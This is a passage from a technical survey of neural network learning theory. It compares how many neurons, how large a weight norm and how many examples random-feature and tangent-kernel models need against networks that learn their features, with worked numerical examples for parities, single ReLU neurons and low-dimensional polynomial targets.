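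The d² in the norm calculation thus reflects a real limitation of the kernel, not an artefact of the proof, because the kernel gives the same eigenvalue to every quadratic function and about d²/2 of these are independent. The limitation doesn't come from the network's architecture, since Wei and colleagues show that a regularized network free to choose its neurons can learn the same data from about d examples. The label is also the product of two signs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ (before scaling), which makes it the simplest case of a sparse parity, a product of a few sign-valued inputs. Parities of more signs have higher degree and need a larger norm.

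### A bound far above the true norm

Other proofs give much larger numbers for similar targets. Theorem 3.4 of Yehudai and Shamir writes a polynomial as an infinite network over random features. For a polynomial of degree at most k with coefficients of size at most α, where α is at least 1, they find a weight function g with

|g(w)| ≤ α^k (A/a)^k (12d)^(2k²).

Here a and A are the smallest and largest of the first k Taylor coefficients of the activation. The theorem requires an analytic activation (one that equals its Taylor series), and the polynomial may contain only degrees that appear in this series. The network therefore cannot represent the missing degrees here either.

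For d = 10, k = 2 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is 120⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁶. Theorem 3.1 uses this bound as the norm of the target weights, and the required width grows with its sixth power, which is about 6 × 10⁹⁹. With the factor 64/ε⁴ and ε = 0.1, the width must be at least 4 × 10¹⁰⁵, which is more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Almost all of this comes from the proof. For comparison, take ReLU random features with Gaussian weights and inputs on the unit sphere. Their kernel has the series

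1/(2π) + t/4 + t²/(4π) + …

A quadratic polynomial in 10 variables with coefficients of at most 1 has a constant of at most 1, a linear part whose coefficient vector has a squared length of at most 10, and a quadratic part. The matrix of the quadratic part has 10 diagonal entries of at most 1 and 90 others of at most 1/2, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most 32.5. Dividing each of these by its coefficient in the series gives a squared norm of at most

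2π + 4·10 + 4π·32.5 ≈ 455.

The norm is therefore at most about 21 instead of 4 × 10¹⁶. Using 21 in the same width formula reduces the required width to about 6 × 10¹³ neurons. That is still far more than anyone would use, but the remaining excess comes from the analysis of training, not from the size of the weights needed to represent the polynomial.

The comparison is approximate because the two calculations use different activations and weight distributions. In addition, Yehudai and Shamir bound the largest value of g, whereas the kernel norm measures its root mean square. These differences cannot explain a factor of 10¹⁵. Yehudai and Shamir offer the theorem as a simple, self-contained proof that networks can learn polynomials, and did not optimise the constants.

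The growth with the input dimension d is a property of the function. For fixed degree k and coefficients of at most 1, the norm can grow like d^(k/2), while the bound grows like d^(2k²). For quadratics these rates are d and d⁸, so going from 10 to 100 input coordinates multiplies the norm by about ten and the bound by a hundred million.

### Two measures of smoothness

The condition of Allen-Zhu and colleagues depends, like the corollary of Arora and colleagues, on the Taylor coefficients of the target's activation. For φ(z) = Σ c_i z^i, the constant that determines the number of examples is

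C Σ (i + 1)^1.75 |c_i|,

where C is a large number such as 10,000. The constant that determines the width contains C^i|c_i| instead, so it penalises high powers far more severely.

Arora and colleagues illustrate the difference with φ(z) = z·arctan(z/2), whose series is

z²/2 − z⁴/24 + z⁶/160 − …

Each coefficient is less than a quarter the size of the one before it. For ‖β‖ = 1, the corollary therefore bounds the norm of φ(β·x) by 3.7, and the network can learn the function from a modest number of examples. Arora and colleagues report that the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues does not cover this function, because the powers of a large constant outweigh the shrinking coefficients and the sum diverges.

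In the conference version of the theorem, this objection applies only to the constant for the width. The constant for the number of examples is finite, at about 4.4C. Cutting off the series, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues do for tanh, makes the width finite too. For an error of 0.01, the first two terms are enough, since the next is at most 1/160 when |z| ≤ 1. With C = 10,000, the width constant of z²/2 − z⁴/24 is about 10¹⁵, and the required width is a polynomial in this constant. Smaller errors need more terms, and each additional term multiplies the constant by tens of millions.

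The scaling on the sphere applies to both measures. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume target weights of length 1. For weights of length B, they replace φ(z) with φ(Bz), which multiplies the coefficient c_i by B^i. For β·x to be of order 1, B must be √d. This multiplies the quadratic coefficient by d and the fourth-degree coefficient by d², the same growth as the eigenvalue rule gives.

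## Which functions need very large weights or very many neurons?

The norms in the last section came from the eigenvalues of one kernel, so other features might represent the same functions with small weights and few neurons. This is possible for any single target, because someone who knows the target can include it among the features. But a simple counting argument shows that no set of features chosen in advance does this for every member of a large family of uncorrelated functions.

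### Counting parities

Let the d coordinates of an input be independent random signs, +1 or −1. For a set S of k coordinates, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the coordinates in S. Every parity has mean square 1. Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is a product of one or more independent random signs, which averages to 0. The parities of k coordinates therefore behave like C(d,k) perpendicular vectors of length 1, where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates from d.

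Now fix any m features before anyone chooses S. Their linear combinations form a space of dimension at most m, which has a basis of at most m perpendicular functions e_j of mean square 1. The best combination of the features explains a share Σ (E[e_j χ_S])² of the mean square of χ_S. Adding up over all the parities, each e_j contributes at most its own mean square, which is 1. The shares of all the parities thus add up to at most m, and the average share is at most

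m/C(d,k).

For d = 50 and k = 5, there are 2,118,760 parities. Ten thousand features explain on average at most 0.47 percent of a parity's variance, and they explain more than half of the variance for fewer than 1 percent of the parities. Reaching an average squared error of one half requires more than a million features. Each neuron has 50 tangent features, so the frozen-switch network needs at least 21,188 neurons to reach that error.

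The bound also applies to random features, since it holds for every draw of the hidden weights. If the distribution of those weights is symmetric across coordinates, as the Gaussian is, the features explain the same expected share of every parity, so the bound on the average applies to each parity separately. ReLU neurons without biases can represent only sums of linear and even functions, so they explain none of a parity with k = 5 at any width.

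The count also gives a lower bound on the number of examples a kernel method needs. With n examples, the method returns a function Σ b_i K(x, x_i), which lies in a space of dimension at most n that does not depend on the labels. Hsu (2025) shows in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* that guaranteeing an expected squared error of ε for every k-bit parity therefore takes at least (1 − ε)·C(d,k) examples. This holds even if one may choose the inputs, provided one does so before seeing any labels. Other algorithms that choose their inputs this way can learn a k-bit parity from a number of examples polynomial in k and log d. Hsu traces the argument back to a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) applies the argument to methods with n examples and m features. The learned function then lies in a space of dimension at most min(n,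 m), so neither n nor m can be small.

### From a count to a norm

If m exceeds C(d,k), the count no longer rules out a good fit, but the output weights must then have a large norm. Write the network as

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s h_s(x),

where each feature h_s has mean square at most 1, and suppose that f approximates χ_S with a mean squared error of at most 1/4. The root mean square error is then at most 1/2, so E[f χ_S] is at least 1/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[f χ_S] is also at most ‖a‖√q_S, where

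q_S = (1/m) Σ (E[h_s χ_S])²

is the average squared correlation between the features and the parity.

Because the parities are perpendicular, the values q_S add up to at most 1 over all S. Their average is at most 1/C(d,k), so at least half the parities have a q_S of no more than twice that. For those parities,

‖a‖ ≥ ½√(C(d,k)/2).

For d = 50 and k = 5, this norm is about 515 at any width. With 10 billion neurons, a typical output weight of only about 0.005 produces it.

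The bound does not depend on the width, so it also holds for kernel norms. At M = 515 and ε = 0.1, the rule of 2M²/ε² examples gives about 53 million, which is enough but may not all be necessary. Any kernel needs at least 1.6 million examples to reach a squared error of 1/4, by the counting argument. Both numbers grow in proportion to C(d,k), so the large norm reflects a real need for more examples when the features are fixed.

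### A single ReLU neuron

Much simpler targets can also require very large weights. Yehudai and Shamir study a single neuron,

max(0, w*·x + b*),

with standard Gaussian inputs. Their bound for linear targets is the same kind of count with only d perpendicular functions, the input coordinates, and the average error there is 1 − m/d. A neuron with a large weight vector is much harder, because it can be used to build exponentially many nearly uncorrelated functions.

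Their Theorem 4.1 concerns weight vectors w* of length d³. It allows features of the form f_s(Wx), where W is a random matrix whose rows have length 1 and f_s is any function that is not exponentially large. This includes random networks of any depth. The theorem gives a bias b*, of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, that makes the neuron hard for every direction of w*. If a combination Σ u_s f_s(Wx) has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with probability exponentially close to 1 over the draw of W,

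m · max|u_s| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴).

In the usual scaling, the left side is √m · max|a_s|, which is close to the norm ‖a‖ when the output weights have similar sizes. The width or the weights must therefore grow exponentially with d. The constant c does not depend on d, but the theorem does not specify its value. If c were 0.1, the bound would exceed 1 only for d above about 280.

The proof uses a triangle wave built from ReLUs:

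ψ(z) = −1 + max(0, z + a) − 2max(0, z + a − 2) + 2max(0, z + a − 4) − …,

with a = 6d² + 1. Between −a and a, this function rises from −1 to 1 and falls back to −1 in every interval of length 4. For a vector w of length d, w·x has standard deviation d. The input w·x thus typically ranges over many periods of the wave and almost never leaves the interval from −a to a.

Waves in different directions are nearly uncorrelated. For Gaussian inputs and two frequency vectors s and t,

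E[sin(s·x) sin(t·x)] = ½exp(−‖s − t‖²/2) − ½exp(−‖s + t‖²/2).

The main frequency of ψ(w·x) is (π/2)w, which has length 1.57d. If s and t have this length and are perpendicular, both exponents are about −2.5d². Two random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so the waves are nearly uncorrelated, much like the parities. Yehudai and Shamir's Proposition 4.2 shows that, for any fixed function f, the average over random w of the squared correlation between f(x) and ψ(w·x) is at most 20·E[f²]·exp(−cd).

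Suppose the features could approximate every neuron with weight vector w, for any bias. They could then also approximate the wave ψ(w·x), which is a sum of about 6d² such neurons with different biases and coefficients of at most 2. But for most w, each feature has an exponentially small correlation with the wave, so a combination of features with modest weights misses nearly all of the wave, whose mean square is at least 1/6. At least one bias must therefore give a neuron that the features cannot approximate. Rotating w and the rows of W together does not change the problem, so the same bias gives such a neuron for every direction of w.

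The errors of 6d² neurons can add up, so this argument needs each neuron's error to be very small, with a root mean square of order 1/d². Yehudai and Shamir turn this into a constant error by multiplying the neuron by d², which raises its weight norm from d to d³. (The steps of their proof give a root mean square error of 1/50, which is stricter than the mean squared error of 1/50 in the theorem.)

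A neuron with weight norm d³ has outputs of size about d³ or more. For d = 100 that is a million, so an error of 0.02 is a relative error of about one part in 50 million. Remark 4.2 shows how to trade the norm against the error. For a weight vector of length 1, the bound applies only to root mean square errors below 1/(50d³), which is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 100. It therefore does not rule out using a small number of random features to roughly approximate an ordinary neuron.

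Theorem 4.2 drops the assumption that the features depend on a random projection of the input, so it covers tangent features and kernel methods, whose features are the functions K(x, x_i). Without the symmetry of the random projection, the theorem shows only that the neuron is hard for some direction w*, because a distribution of features could favour a particular direction and include the neuron with that direction.

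### No limit on the weights

The condition on max|u_s| leaves open whether moderately many features with very large weights could approximate the neuron. If two features are nearly identical and each is nearly uncorrelated with the target, their difference may still match the target well when multiplied by a large number. Bounding each feature's correlation with the target does not rule out such an approximation. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition was unnecessary, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved the conjecture in *Approximate is Good Enough*.

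They bound the dimension of the space that the features span. This space contains every linear combination, so the size of the weights does not matter. Suppose a family contains t functions of mean square 1 whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/(2t) in size. The smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is then at least 1/2. For any distribution of features that achieves an expected squared error of at most ε on every function in the family, the number of features must be at least

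(1 − 2ε)t.

For perfectly uncorrelated functions such as parities, the factor improves to 1 − ε, as in the count above.

Triangle waves in random directions give an exponentially large t. Following Yehudai and Shamir's outline, Kamath and colleagues conclude that for any distribution of features, some ReLU neuron with weight norm of order d³ or less and bias of order d⁴ or less requires exponentially many features. This holds for any mean squared error below 1/2 and any output weights. They also prove that a kernel method needs at least as many examples as the number of features in such a bound, so learning these neurons with any fixed kernel takes exponentially many examples.

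Their bound allows for random features and small errors, which matters because exact representation can require far more features. They describe families of 2^b functions on 2^b inputs for which about 1/ε² random features are enough for an error of ε when the input distribution is known. Representing the same functions exactly takes a number of features exponential in b.

These results are for the squared error. Lower bounds for arbitrary features are much harder to prove for classification, which requires only the correct sign. Kamath and colleagues consider the d simple classifiers that each output one coordinate of a vector of random signs. Any set of features that can classify all of them well must grow in proportion to d, whereas an algorithm that compares the d classifiers directly needs only about log d examples. They also show that for any explicit family, a lower bound growing faster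 than every polynomial in the lengths of the descriptions of the inputs and functions would imply equally strong bounds on the size of two-layer threshold circuits. Proving such circuit bounds is a long-standing open problem. For the hinge loss, they cite an earlier result that the norm must grow at least like the square root of the number of nearly uncorrelated targets, the same rate as in the norm bound for parities above. A similar bound on the number of features has not yet been proved.

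Wei and colleagues could prove their d² bound for classification because it concerns only the tangent and random-feature kernels, and it grows only polynomially.

### How steep the target is

The hard neurons above are very steep, and steepness largely determines how many random features are needed. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) studies how many random ReLU neurons with biases are needed to approximate any one function on the cube [−1, 1]^d with slope at most L, to a root mean square error of ε. The inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube, and the output weights are unrestricted.

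Their lower bound counts sine waves of the form √2 sin(π K·x), together with the matching cosines, where K is a vector of integers. These functions are perpendicular on the cube and have slopes of up to √2π‖K‖. Let Q(k) be the number of integer vectors of length at most k in d dimensions. If the distribution of the neurons treats all coordinates alike, fewer than

Q(L/(18ε))/4

neurons succeed with probability less than one half on at least one of the waves.

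For d = 100, Q(1) is 201 and Q(2) is about 64 million. If the waves have mean square 1 and the error is 0.25, the bound is therefore about 50 neurons for slopes up to 4.5 and 16 million for slopes up to 9.

The upper bound uses the same waves. A function with a limited slope has little weight on high frequencies, so dropping all waves beyond a length of order L/ε changes it only slightly. Hsu and colleagues write each remaining wave as an average over random ReLU neurons and apply a concentration inequality. The resulting width is of order

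(d²L⁶/ε⁶) · Q(2L/ε)²,

up to a logarithm of the failure probability. The distribution of the neurons depends on L, ε and d but not on the target. The two bounds match up to constant factors in the exponent, which is of order

min( (L²/ε²) ln(dε²/L² + 2), d ln(L²/(dε²) + 2) ).

The width is polynomial in d if L/ε stays fixed as d grows, with a power that increases with L²/ε². It is polynomial in L/ε if d is fixed, and exponential in d if L/ε grows at least as fast as √d.

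This agrees with Yehudai and Shamir's remark about scaling. A ReLU neuron with weight norm 1 has slope 1, so approximating it to a fixed accuracy takes only polynomially many random neurons, while one with weight norm d³ falls in the exponential range.

Hsu and colleagues also give an explicit hard function. For d = 50 and slopes of about 10, it is

√2 sin(π(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)),

which depends on the sum of only five coordinates. The same function of any other five coordinates is equally hard for random neurons, and there are C(50,5) such choices. At an error of 0.25, the bound is a quarter of that number, about 530,000 neurons.

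### Which polynomial degrees fit

These theorems show that some member of a family, or one specially chosen function, is hard. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension*, calculate the error for any given target, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d as the dimension d goes to infinity.

If the number of neurons is much larger than d^ℓ and much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), random features fit only the part of the target of degree at most ℓ. No choice of output weights makes the error smaller than the mean square of the higher-degree parts. Tangent features fit one degree more with the same number of neurons, because each neuron has d of them. When the two models have the same number of trained weights, they fit the same degrees.

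Because the ordinary ReLU lacks the odd degrees above 1, Ghorbani and colleagues use a shifted ReLU, max(0, z − 0.5), in their simulations.

The table applies their formula to a single ReLU neuron max(0, w*·x) with ‖w*‖ = 1, whose mean square is 0.5.

| Number of neurons | Highest degree, random features | Error left | Highest degree, tangent features | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between d and d² | 1 | 0.091 | 2 | 0.011 |
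| between d² and d³ | 2 | 0.011 | 3 | 0.011 |
| between d³ and d⁴ | 3 | 0.011 | 4 | 0.0046 |
| between d⁴ and d⁵ | 4 | 0.0046 | 5 | 0.0046 |

Random features cannot learn the target neuron exactly at a polynomial width, although gradient descent on a single neuron can. But with fewer than d³ neurons, random features already capture about 98 percent of the target's mean square, so the disadvantage of fixed features shows only at high accuracy. The disadvantage is much greater for targets that have no low-degree part.

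In their simulations, one quadratic target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Random features predicted it no better than a constant did in dimensions from 20 to 100, while tangent features learned it. On the cubic target Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i), tangent features failed too, in dimensions 30 and 50. Neurons pointing along the coordinate axes did far better with only their output weights fitted, but choosing those directions requires knowing the target.

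Ghorbani and colleagues prove a similar limit based on the number of examples. With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, no kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs can learn more than a degree-ℓ polynomial approximation of the target. This includes the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁ and d = 100, doing better than predicting zero with such a kernel takes about a million examples. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises the kernel norm, achieves the best error possible with these kernels, even when the penalty is so small that it fits the training examples almost exactly. When both the width and the number of examples are limited, they conjecture that the smaller of the two determines the degree that can be learned.

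### Targets built by composition

All these lower bounds grow with the input dimension. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, keep the input on a circle, so it effectively has one coordinate, and make the target harder by repeatedly applying the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying it L times gives a triangle wave with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers of two neurons each computes this wave exactly, with a total weight size of at most 6L. A two-layer network needs about one neuron per corner, or roughly 2^L, even with freely chosen weights.

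On the circle, the tangent kernel's eigenvalue at frequency k falls like 1/k², and adding layers changes only the constant. The squared kernel norm of the triangle wave therefore grows like 4^L. Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that regression with the tangent kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples, while the best method for their class of deep networks needs between L³ and L⁴, up to constants and logarithms. For L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million, L³ is 1,728 and L⁴ is about 21,000.

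The figure of 4^L may be too high. It comes from applying a bound on the worst function with a given kernel norm to the triangle wave, which need not be the worst. A rough count gives about 2^L examples. To fit frequency 2^(L−1), the kernel method must also fit the lower frequencies, which have larger eigenvalues. There are about 2^L sines and cosines up to that frequency, and estimating their coefficients takes a similar number of examples, about 4,000 for L = 12. The growth would still be exponential, but it would overtake L⁴ only for L above 16.

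The comparison also does not cover training. In the experiments, no network learned the triangle wave for L of about 5 or more, and each ended with the same error as a constant prediction. For smooth targets such as cos(πz), at up to 5 times that frequency, the tangent kernel did about as well as a trained network on small samples and better on large ones.

Ganguli and Constantinescu compared the tangent kernel with an ordinarily trained two-layer network on parities. With d = 30, k = 4 and 10,000 examples, the kernel had a squared error of 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero, while the network, with 512 neurons, reached 3 × 10⁻⁷. There are 27,405 such parities, so any kernel trained on 10,000 examples must have an error of at least 0.64 when averaged over all of them. For k = 3 there are only 4,060 parities, and the kernel's error fell to 0.76 with 5,000 examples.

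## Does a large norm mean that a network cannot learn the function?

A large kernel norm means a function has no small target weights over a fixed set of random or tangent features. Under some conditions, it also means a kernel method needs many examples to learn the function. Gradient descent on the actual network may still learn the function, because training can move the hidden weights far enough to change the features.

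### From a large norm to many examples

The rule gives a sufficient number of examples, 2M²/ε², so a large M does not by itself show that fewer would fail. M is the norm of the exact target, and a function with a much smaller norm may closely approximate it. The kernel may also suit the target. For example, if K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′), then f has norm 1, and one noiseless example where f is nonzero is enough to learn it.

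A kernel method does need many examples if every function near the target has a large norm and we must choose the kernel before knowing which of many uncorrelated functions is the target. The parities of the last section meet both conditions. The counting argument for them assumes that the features do not depend on the labels, so it does not apply to a network that changes its hidden weights in response to the labels.

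### Neurons that training can choose

The kernel norm measures the weights a function needs when the neurons come from a fixed distribution. The variation norm allows any neurons. Take hidden weight vectors of length 1 and leave out the factor 1/√m, so that f(x) = Σ a_s σ(w_s·x). The variation norm of f is the smallest total of the absolute output weights, Σ |a_s|, over all ways of writing f, including those with infinitely many neurons. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, compares it with the kernel norm for random hidden weights on the same unit sphere. (As before, kernel norms are about √d times as large there as for Gaussian hidden weights.)

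The kernel norm is at least as large as the other norm, because the root mean square of a weight function is at least its average absolute value. The two norms differ most when a function needs only a few kinds of neuron. Suppose all the weight must fall on a fraction q of the random neurons, with a weight of 1/q on each. The average is 1 for any q, but the root mean square is 1/√q, which is 100 for q = 1/10,000 and grows without limit as q shrinks.

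A single ReLU neuron max(0, w·x) is the extreme case. Its variation norm is at most the length of w, but its kernel norm is infinite if the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere. For a neuron with a weight vector of length 1, the part of degree k has a mean square equal to the eigenvalue μ_k times the number of independent harmonics of that degree. The eigenvalue rule divides this by μ_k, so each degree adds its number of harmonics to the squared kernel norm. The ReLU contains the degrees 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on without end, so the sum is infinite. The table shows the kernel norm needed to reproduce the neuron up to a given degree when d = 100.

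| Degrees reproduced | Kernel norm | Share of the neuron's mean square left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 10 | 18% |
| up to 2 | 72 | 2.3% |
| up to 4 | 2,100 | 0.9% |
| all | infinite | 0 |

As with the number of neurons in the last section, the required norm becomes large only for the last few percent. A network can also turn one of its neurons in the right direction. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues) cites a result that a network with one hidden neuron can be trained to learn such a target from about d log d examples, or roughly 460 for d = 100.

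Bach bounds the number of examples needed in terms of the variation norm. The bound assumes n training examples, inputs of length at most 1 and a loss of slope at most 1. Among all functions of variation norm at most V, the largest gap between training loss and loss on new inputs is then at most 4V/√n in expectation. This bound does not depend on the dimension or the number of neurons. For V = 10, 160,000 examples are enough to make the expected largest gap at most 0.1.

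The advantage extends to any function that depends on a few directions. If f(x) = φ(w·x), the variation norm depends on φ and the length of w but not on d, whereas the kernel norm can be infinite even if φ has nearly d/2 derivatives. For a target that depends on s unknown directions and has a limited slope, Bach's bound on the excess error with n examples falls like n^(−1/(s+3)), up to a logarithm and a factor √d. Without the assumption about directions, it falls like n^(−1/(d+3)). Ignoring the logarithms, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples for s = 1, and about 10³¹ times as many for a general function of 100 coordinates.

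These bounds assume that one can find the best function of a given variation norm. The natural method adds one neuron at a time, each time choosing the neuron most correlated with the remaining error. Bach notes that for ReLUs, finding this neuron is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor of the best. He tried easier approximate versions of the problem but found none that can provably be solved in polynomial time without exponentially many examples. A small variation norm therefore means that few examples contain enough information to learn the function, but it remains open whether an algorithm can do so quickly.

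### Weight decay

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, in effect penalises the variation norm. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output weight a by a positive number and dividing its hidden weights w by the same number leaves its output unchanged. Among these rescalings, the penalty a² + ‖w‖² is smallest when |a| = ‖w‖, where it equals 2|a|‖w‖. For example, a neuron with |a| = 1 and ‖w‖ = 4 has a penalty of 17, and rebalancing it to |a| = ‖w‖ = 2 lowers the penalty to 8. When every neuron is balanced this way, the total penalty is twice the sum that defines the variation norm. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) credits this equivalence to a 2014 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues.

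The penalty can help a lot on the XOR-type data from earlier, on which the tangent kernel needs about d² examples. Wei and colleagues add it to the logistic loss, with a coefficient that shrinks polynomially in n. They prove that, for a network with at least four neurons, the global minimum misclassifies at most a fraction of order √(d/n) of new inputs, so about d examples are enough.

The proof uses the fact that, as the penalty coefficient goes to zero, the minimiser approaches the network with the largest margin for its norm. On this data, four neurons with a total output weight of 4 compute |x₁| − |x₂|. When the inputs are scaled to length 1, the outputs are ±1/√(d − 1), so the margin per unit of norm is 1/(4√(d − 1)). The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the inverse square of this margin, which is 16(d − 1), or about 1,600 for d = 100. For the tangent features, the inverse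 square is about 120,000.

In experiments on artificial data by Wei and colleagues, networks trained with an explicit penalty generalised better than networks trained without one. The theorem applies to the global minimum and does not show that gradient descent finds it. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks and under smoothness conditions that exclude the ReLU.

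### Learning the relevant directions in one step

For some targets, a proof can follow gradient descent itself as it learns better features. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, study targets that are polynomials of degree p in only r unknown directions of a Gaussian input with d coordinates. A fixed kernel needs about d^p examples for degree p, however few directions matter. Their network learns the target from about

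d²r + d·r^p

examples, leaving out logarithms and a factor for how unevenly the target depends on its directions. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, that is about 21,600 instead of 100 million.

The algorithm differs from ordinary training. It subtracts a linear fit from the labels and starts from paired neurons. It then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay strong enough to erase their initial values. After that it draws new random biases and trains only the output weights.

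The single step works because of the form of its gradient. For neuron s, with a weight vector w_s of length 1, the gradient of the squared loss is approximately

−(2/√(2π)) a_s H w_s,

where H is the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. The target does not change in irrelevant directions, so H sends every vector into the r-dimensional space of relevant ones. Take the target

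(z² − 1)/2 + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4√3), with z = x₁.

The fourth-degree term has an average second derivative of zero, so the only non-zero entry of H is a 1 in the first position. The gradient for neuron s is then about −0.8 a_s times the first coordinate of w_s. It points along the first axis, and after the step all the neurons do too.

Most of the examples are needed to estimate the gradient. Its useful part has length of order 1/√d, while the average over n examples has a random error of order √(d/n), so the error is smaller than the useful part only when n exceeds about d².

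The hidden weights now lie almost entirely in r dimensions, and the earlier random-features argument applies again. To represent powers of a single variable z between −1 and 1, Damian and colleagues write them as averages over ReLUs with a random sign c = ±1 and a random bias b spread evenly between −1 and 1:

1 = E[6b σ(cz + b)] and z = E[2c σ(cz + b)].

Higher powers have similar formulas, also with bounded weights. For r directions, the root mean square of the target output weights grows like r^(p/2), while fixed features would need d^(p/2). In the example with d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, the two rates give 4 and 10,000. The remaining steps are the same as before, except that weight decay keeps the norm of the trained output weights no larger than that of the target weights.

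Damian and colleagues tested the fourth-degree target above with d = 10 and networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons. Their algorithm learned the target almost completely. Random features and tangent features learned only the quadratic term, which left half of the target's mean square unexplained.

The proof needs H to have rank r, so that the gradient reveals every relevant direction. It also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, and Damian and colleagues leave joint training for future work.

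### When the gradient reveals little

If H is zero, the first gradient step provides almost no information about the target. H is zero for He_p(u·x), the Hermite polynomial of degree p ≥ 3 in one unknown direction u, because Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated on Gaussian inputs. Two such targets with directions u and v, scaled to mean square 1, have correlation (u·v)^p. For u·v = 0.1 and p = 6, the correlation is one in a million, so a learner that has not yet found the direction can barely distinguish the two targets from their labels.

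Damian and colleagues turn this into a lower bound that also applies to networks. With the squared loss, gradient descent uses the labels only through averages of y·h(x), for various functions h. If a learner can request polynomially many such averages, each with an error of up to τ, it can succeed only if τ is at most about d^(−p/4), up to logarithmic factors. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, which suggests that gradient descent needs about d^(p/2) examples. For d = 100 and p = 6 that is a million, compared with 10¹² for a fixed kernel. Damian and colleagues call the step from τ to the number of examples heuristic, because the lower bound lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas sampling errors are random.

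Parities show the same effect. At an initial output of zero, the gradient of a neuron's weight on coordinate j is proportional to the average of χ_S(x)·x_j over the inputs on which the neuron is active. If j belongs to S, the two factors of x_j cancel, leaving the correlation between the neuron's switch and the parity of the other k − 1 coordinates in S. For d = 50 and k = 5, there are C(49,4) = 211,876 such parities, and their squared correlations with one switch add up to at most 1/2, so a typical correlation is at most about 0.0015. The random error of an average over n examples is about 0.7/√n, which falls to 0.0015 only when n reaches about 212,000.

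Different neurons can provide different evidence, so more neurons can make up for fewer examples. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, work out this trade-off for two-layer networks. They count neurons by effective width, R. This is the smallest number of dimensions in which some linear space approximates all the neurons' outputs to within δ in variation norm. Ten thousand copies of one neuron have an effective width of 1. Their learner receives each gradient entry with an error of up to τ and leaves the hidden weights unchanged if all the entries it receives are zero. For k-bit parities and hidden weights that are not negative, R must be at least about d^(k−1)τ². With τ² ≈ 1/n, this becomes

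n·R ≈ d^(k−1),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. For d = 50 and k = 5, the product is about 6 million. Leaving out those factors, an effective width of 1,000 would need about 6,000 examples, and an effective width of 10 about 600,000. With fixed features, both the number of neurons and the number of examples must exceed a million to reach a squared error of 1/2.

A matching construction achieves the trade-off. Each neuron sums a pool of s coordinates and applies tanh. Smaller pools give a stronger signal, of order s^(−(k−1)/2), but about (d/s)^(k−1) ln d pools are needed to ensure that any given k − 1 relevant coordinates appear together in one of them. The learner then identifies the relevant coordinates from the gradients in one round. This update rule is designed for the task, and ordinary gradient descent may use the information in the gradients less efficiently. For general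 hidden weights, the proven lower bound on R is weaker by a factor of d.

Singh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the norm of the output weights when the initial features do not depend on the target, their effective width R is a tenth of n, and n is well below d^(k/2). For about 80 percent of the parities, output weights that fit every example must have a total absolute size of at least 0.67/δ for tanh neurons, which is 67 for δ = 0.01. This makes the examples hard to fit by changing the output weights alone, but it can also help the hidden layer learn, because the error remains and keeps changing the hidden weights. Once R is comparable to n, the output layer may fit the examples before the hidden layer has learned anything useful.

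In the experiments, with k = 3 and d between 5 and 11 coordinates, the effective width summed over training until success grew roughly as d². With 10 coordinates, a larger effective width made networks fit the training examples faster, but beyond a certain point they did not reach good test accuracy any sooner. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens because the output layer fits the examples quickly, but the experiments are small and do not isolate that cause.

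### When training is lazy

None of this helps a network whose training stays in the lazy regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace that regime to the scale of the output and give a test for it. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f₀ is the initial output, y is the target, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, at the start. When the quantity is small, a gradient step that removes a noticeable share of the loss changes the first derivatives by a much smaller share. The test gives a sufficient condition, so training may be lazy even when the quantity is large.

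For a two-layer network with a factor α in front of the sum, the quantity is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mα). With α = 1/√m, the factor used in the proofs above, both terms are 0.01 at a width of 10,000 and approach zero as the width grows. With α = 1/m, the second term is 1 at every width. In the linear example, each neuron would have to move by 2 instead of 0.02 to change the output by β·x. About 48 percent of the switches would flip at x = β, compared with 0.8 percent for α = 1/√m, and the frozen-switch model would no longer describe the network.

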